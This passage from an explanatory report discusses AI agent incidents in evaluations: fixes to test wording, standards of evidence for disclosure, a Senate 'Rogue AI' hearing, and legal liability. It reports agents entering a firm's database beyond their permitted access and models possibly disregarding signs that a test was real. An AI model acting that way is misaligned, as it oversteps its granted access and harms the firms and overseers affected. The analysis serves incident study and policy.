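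Some fixes help whichever explanation is right, so they needn't wait for a finding about motive. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that a task is solvable, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording was false, so it could mislead a sincere agent or give a biased one an excuse. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Changes to training need stronger evidence, because they affect everything the model does. Anthropic now regrets leaving out the training exercises on accepting impossible tasks, a decision it based partly on weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

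The standard of evidence for disclosure should depend on the claim. A firm whose database an agent has entered needs to know promptly, and good evidence of the entry is enough to justify telling it. The firm can replace its passwords without knowing whether the agent meant any harm. Public statements about motive can wait, or can say which questions are unresolved. On August 31, Anthropic wrote that its models "may have" interpreted evidence to protect a belief, and said it had not yet answered whether they knowingly disregarded signs that the situation was real. That statement reflected the evidence better than its July verdict had.

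Politicians will draw conclusions in the meantime. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, spoke at a US Senate hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he asked that policymakers have "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". The word "rogue" suggests an agent with purposes of its own, but Anthropic found no such purposes in its four incidents.

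Liability needs the most care, because a mistake may penalize someone who doesn't deserve it. In most civil cases, a claimant must show that a fact is more likely true than not. Some American claims, such as fraud, often require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A 68% probability that the database entry was a means would meet the ordinary civil standard on that one point but fall far short of the criminal one.

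Even then, the agent's aim would be only part of the case. The claimant would also have to prove that the developer or tester was at fault, for instance because they left a network open or ignored earlier warnings. Emails, contracts and configuration records can show fault without any theory of what the model believed. If a claim does depend on the agent's state of mind, the court should hear from an expert who can rerun the model and who was not chosen or paid by the developer.
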